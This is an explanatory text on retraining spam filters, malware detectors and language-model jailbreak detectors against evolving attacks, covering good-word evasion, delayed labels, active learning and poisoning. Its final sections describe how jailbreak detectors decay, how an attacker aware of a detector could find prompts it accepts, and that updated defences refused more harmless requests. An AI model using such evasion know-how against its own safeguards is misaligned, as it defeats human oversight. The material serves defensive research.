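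The developer then collects examples of the new disguise, along with legitimate messages that resemble it, such as notes from colleagues containing "free" and "draft". Without those notes, retraining could make the filter treat the two words together as a sign of spam. The few reported messages cover only some variants, so the developer generates more, with other spellings of "pills" and other good words in place of "draft". These examples need extra weight in training, because a few hundred messages among half a million would hardly change the filter.

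Before release, the developer tests the new version on messages kept out of training: examples of the new attack, older attacks that the filter already stops, and recent legitimate mail. The legitimate sample has to be large because a filter that blocks none of 3,000 legitimate messages could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

A cautious developer first runs the new version alongside the old one, without letting it affect delivery, and has people review the messages on which the two disagree. The developer then releases the new version to a small share of accounts and watches how often users move messages out of the spam folder. The developer keeps the old version, with its threshold and list of features, in case the new one starts blocking legitimate mail. Restoring the old version also lets the disguise through again, so the developer may need a temporary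 rule against "p1lls".

### The retraining experiment

Lowd and Meek used 10,000 Hotmail messages from the first eight days of May 2004 to test retraining on disguised spam. They split these messages at random into 5,000 for retraining and 5,000 for testing. The original training set of 500,000 messages was older and came from other users.

To disguise the spam in the retraining half, they added good words to each message, one at a time, until the filter delivered it. They picked the words at random from lists of 1,000 found by the First-N and Best-N searches. If the filter still blocked a message after 100 words, they restored the original. They left the legitimate messages unchanged.

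The 5,000 messages would have made up only about 1% of the enlarged training set, so Lowd and Meek duplicated them to increase their weight. They tried between one and 100 copies of each message. With 100 copies, the new messages would have made up half of the set. They kept the number of copies that worked best on disguised and undisguised test messages, counting both equally.

The table shows how the amount of blocked spam changed compared with the original filter when there was no attack:

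| Filter and word list | Original filter, disguised spam | Retrained filter, disguised spam | Retrained filter, ordinary spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | −62.52% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | −87.22% | +1.38% | +1.38% |
| Maximum entropy, First-N | −99.76% | +0.30% | +0.60% |
| Maximum entropy, Best-N | −99.94% | −0.15% | +0.90% |

Retraining removed almost all the damage. Before it, the maximum entropy filter let through nearly all the disguised spam. Afterwards, it did about as well as naive Bayes, relative to its own starting point. Lowd and Meek take this as a sign that the maximum entropy filter depends more on frequent retraining than naive Bayes does.

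The filter could recover so completely because the messages used to retrain it contained the attacker's words. If half of the 5,000 messages were spam and each received 20 words, every word on a list of 1,000 would occur about 50 times in the disguised spam, even before duplication. Such words stop being evidence of legitimate mail. But the lists came from searches of the original filter. Lowd and Meek did not search the retrained filter for new good words, although they did search again after strengthening the penalty on large weights. An attacker who searched the retrained filter would probably find some. Their longest First-N runs had found 5,000 good words, so making 1,000 of them useless could leave thousands, although the rest might be weaker.

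The test also favoured the filter in other ways. Both halves came from the same week, so neither ordinary mail nor the attack had time to change. Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies using the test messages, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new mail. But they added only as many words as each message needed, which gave the filter less to learn from. They call the experiment preliminary and describe it as one plausible scenario.

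### How often to update

Whether retraining works in practice depends on who is faster. Lowd and Meek assume "(and hope!)" that a developer can retrain sooner than spammers can find new words. Their query counts allow a rough calculation. First-N needs 3,083 queries on average against naive Bayes. An attacker who sends 1,000 a day and starts just after an update has a word list after about three days. If the developer updates weekly, the attacker can use the list for nearly four days before the next update. In general,

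days of use = days between updates − (queries needed ÷ queries per day).

With 5,000 queries a day, the search takes about 15 hours and leaves more than six days of use.

An update every two days would interrupt the slower search after 2,000 queries, but it would disrupt the search only if the weights changed enough. First-N relies on a message that scores just above the threshold, such as "pills, free, draft, meeting" at 0.7. Adding "regards" (−1.0) gets that message delivered. If an update raises the score to 1.2, adding "regards" no longer works, and the attacker may have to find another starting message. The search can continue if the score rises only to 0.8. Most words found earlier probably remain useful too.

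The weights may well change little at this stage, because the attacker has not yet used the list in a campaign and the new training data contain no examples of it beyond the test messages. Late labels further reduce the data available for an update. If labelling takes two days, the update on day seven can use mail only up to day five, which covers less than two days of a campaign that began on day three.

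### Late and missing labels

Organisers of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by NIST, measured how filters were affected when correct labels arrived late, as part of a spam track that ran from 2005 to 2007. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes a test in which each filter received messages one at a time, gave a verdict and a score, and then immediately received the correct answer, as if from an ideal user.

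Real users read their mail later and in batches. In 2006 the track therefore added a test in which the correct answers arrived after a random delay, averaging 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days of mail. Cormack, in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, reports how often a randomly chosen spam message would get a lower spam score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. The table gives this error across four collections, two public and two private, for five groups' best filters under immediate feedback:

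| Group | Immediate answers | Delayed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelis Assis | 0.030% | 0.191% |
| Tufts University | 0.037% | 0.108% |
| Jozef Stefan Institute | 0.049% | 0.212% |
| Mitsubishi Electric (CRM114) | 0.098% | 0.174% |
| Humboldt University and Strato | 0.167% | 0.217% |

The delay multiplied the best filter's error by more than six but the fifth filter's by only 1.3, so developers who choose a filter from tests that supply labels immediately may pick the wrong one. In principle, a filter could learn from messages not yet labeled, but Cormack saw little sign that any did. A few filters did slightly better with the delay on one private collection.

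The 2007 track also included a test in which some users never reported errors, and a delayed test in which filters stopped receiving correct labels partway through. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* describes 75,419 messages that reached one server between 8 April and 6 July, with labels given for only the first 10,000, or about 12 days of mail at an even rate. According to TREC's published results, one University of Waterloo filter still blocked only 147 of 25,220 legitimate messages and missed 42 of 50,199 spam messages.

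This filter evidently had little need of new labels for three months. Cormack had also concluded in 2006 that the new collections were no harder than the old ones and that "spammers have not defeated filters". Neither result contradicts Lowd and Meek, because TREC replayed mail written before the tests, so the senders could not respond to the filters. The track measured how filters cope with ordinary change and delayed labels, not with senders who search for their weak points.

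### Choosing which messages to label

Users will not label every message, so it matters which ones the developer asks about. In active learning, the program chooses the examples for which it needs labels. Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, tested methods that decide this as each message arrives. One of them requests a label with probability

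b / (b + |p|),

where p is the message's distance from the threshold and b controls how many labels the program requests. With b = 1 in the worked example, "p1lls, free, draft" at −0.2 has an 83% chance of being chosen, and "pills, free" at 4.0 a 20% chance. The filter thus gets most of its labels where its verdict is least certain. A simpler rule requests a label whenever the distance is below a fixed limit and never otherwise.

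These methods needed as little as 10% of the labels that random selection needed for the same accuracy. In one test on 92,189 messages, Sculley set each method to request about 3,000 labels in total. All three active methods requested labels less often as the filter improved, and by the end two of them requested labels for less than 1% of messages. He imagined an email program that asks each user to label one or two messages a day. *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, by Sculley and Wachman, reported accuracy close to that of full labelling with a small fraction of the labels at TREC in 2007.

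Under the fixed limit, a filter that makes mistakes with high confidence never gets the labels that would correct them, a state Sculley calls "never in doubt, but never correct". This did not happen in his tests, because the filters made low-confidence mistakes before high-confidence ones. But a spammer can cause high-confidence mistakes deliberately by adding more good words than are needed to get past the filter. If the limit is 1 and the disguised advertisement scores −2.1, the program never selects it for labeling, while the first rule would still choose it 32% of the time. A developer facing attackers should therefore use some of the labels on messages that the filter classifies as safe.

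### New weights or new features

New labels help only if the filter's features distinguish the messages. The example filter has no weight for "p1lls", so it gives "p1lls, free, draft" and the colleague's note containing "free" and "draft" the same score. Changing the weights of its five words cannot make it block one and deliver the other. The developer has to add a feature, such as the token "p1lls", or a program that converts common misspellings back into ordinary words.

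Retraining the weights is enough when the attack changes how often existing features occur, as in Lowd and Meek's experiment, where all the good words were already among the filters' features. A simple test is to retrain the filter and check how it classifies its own training examples. If it still cannot separate the disguised spam from similar legitimate mail in that set, it probably needs new features or a more flexible kind of classifier.

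Many word-based filters add unfamiliar tokens automatically, but others keep a fixed vocabulary to save memory and time. *Incremental personalized E-mail spam filter using novel TFDCR feature selection* (2019) describes a filter that can update both its weights and its features. A drop in accuracy or a rise in false positives triggers the update, so users must first supply the correct labels for misclassified messages.

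Fawcett expected developers to put less effort into learning algorithms and more into ways to generate features automatically as spammers invented new distortions. A filter that looks for the token "p1lls" catches only that spelling, while one that normalises spellings first catches many. Checking whether the sender has written to the recipient before doesn't depend on spelling.

### Forgotten attacks and new false positives

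A filter trained only on recent mail can stop catching older attacks. This happened in the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues, where abandoned good words became useful again. Keeping all old examples prevents this, but slows training and reduces the influence of new attacks. A common compromise is replay, which mixes a selection of older examples with the new ones.

*McNdroid* (2026) compares the two approaches for malicious Android apps. In one, the program learns from each year's apps without access to earlier years, and in the other it also trains on replayed examples. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, note that the first study of such sequential learning on malware found severe forgetting, and that methods using replay were less affected. For a spam filter, the replayed set should include old disguises that take little effort to produce, because spammers can easily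 return to them.

Retraining can also create new false positives, even when every label is correct. Once spammers paste "draft" into their advertisements, its weight may rise from −1.8 to, say, −0.3. The colleague's note then scores 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 instead of −0.2, and the filter blocks it. Retraining has removed the word's protection for legitimate mail along with the spammer's advantage. Lowd and Meek's table gives only the amount of blocked spam, not the effect on legitimate messages. The developer can raise the threshold, but that lets more spam through. Adding a feature that identifies known correspondents would lower the note's score without lowering the spam's.

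### Learning quickly without learning poison

A filter that learns from each report within minutes can stop a new campaign early, but anyone who sends false reports can change the filter just as quickly. Checking each report first reduces this danger but gives the campaign more time.

Staged admission lets the developer respond quickly while new examples are still being checked. The developer puts newly reported examples in a holding area and uses them only for a narrow temporary rule, such as one against "p1lls". If the reports were false, the rule affects only the few messages that match it. Over the next days, users can correct wrong reports, and the provider can check whether the reports came from accounts opened at the same time. Examples that pass these checks and the usual screening enter training with a low weight, and get full weight only after the new version of the classifier has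 done well on trusted test mail.

In the SpamBayes example of the dictionary attack, 101 attack messages raised the score of "meeting" from 0.09 to 0.68. If each had counted as only a tenth of a message, the score would have risen to 0.23, and the word would still have been evidence of legitimate mail. Even with this low weight, a misspelling that never occurs in legitimate mail would get a score close to 1. The low weight therefore slows the corruption of established words' scores much more than it slows learning about new words. Rare words remain vulnerable, because the score of a surname that had occurred in five legitimate messages would still rise from 0 to 0.67.

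If the holding period lasts three days, any variant that the temporary rule misses gets three more days before the filter can learn about it. The delay helps only if someone uses it to check the messages for poisoning, and even then a focused attack may show no effect until the email it targets arrives.

### How fast classifiers decay today

Attackers also search for ways to evade malware detectors as defenders update them. *Trident* (2026) cites research that found malware authors submitting early versions of their programs to public scanning services and modifying them until no scanner raised an alarm. The main remedy is periodic retraining on samples labelled by experts, which *Trident* describes as effective but expensive and slow.

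Haque and colleagues measured how malware detectors perform without updates. They collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. They held back the last month of each of those two years as the first test. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did.

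| Detector | Malware missed, 2013–14 | Malware missed, 2016–17 | Malware missed, 2018–25 | Harmless apps flagged, 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% | 1.3% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 2.2% | 53.8% | 68.1% | 1.7% |
| Neural network | 2.5% | 52.0% | 64.4% | 1.1% |
| Support vector machine | 4.8% | 55.6% | 69.9% | 1.3% |

Within about three years, the detectors missed half of the malware. They flagged few harmless apps throughout, so a developer who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the decline. These figures are averages, and results varied widely from year to year. The rate of decay also depends on the collection of apps. On an older set, LightGBM already missed 22% of the malware in the year after training, but this rose to only 45% in the later years. Evasion does not account for all of the decay, because Android and ordinary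 apps also changed over the same period.

Classifiers that protect language models can become less accurate within months. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from early 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A company can retrain a separate detector like this one far more often than the large model it protects.

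Weekly retraining restored the detector's performance almost completely. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% without updates. Retraining on the detector's own verdicts worked as well as retraining on human labels. The jailbreaks changed so slowly that each week's detector could still catch most of the next week's.

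Retraining a detector on its own verdicts worked only with enough human labels at the start and frequent updates. Piet and colleagues tested this with human labels for only the first week instead of the first month, and allowed the detector to flag 0.3% of harmless prompts. It caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly updates, 95.6% with monthly updates and 95.5% with updates every two months, which was no better than not retraining. When it retrained on human labels instead, it caught at least 99.6% at every interval.

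The data also made the task easier than it would be against a determined attacker. Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 templates on a public website, sampled according to popularity, and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who did know could look for prompts that the detector confidently accepts, and retraining it on its own classifications would then reinforce the mistake.

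An update can also work after very few examples. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences against jailbreaks, and two of them cut the attacks' success rate more than 15-fold after one example of each attack strategy. One retrained a safety classifier, and the other used text patterns. As with earlier spam filters, the defences generally worked less well against new variants of the same attacks, and the systems generally refused more harmless requests after the update.

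Developers have no examples of a completely new kind of attack to train a detector on. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector weekly, but it caught only 10% and 14% of successful jailbreaks from two automatic generators that were absent from its training data. A second method, which examined a prompt's effect instead of its wording, caught 51% and 79%. Whenever a model gave a harmful answer, this method separated the suspected jailbreak from the request, combined the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counted how many kinds of harm the new answers contained. It flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, too many for automatic retraining, but analysts could use it to find the first examples of a new attack and add them to the detector's training data.
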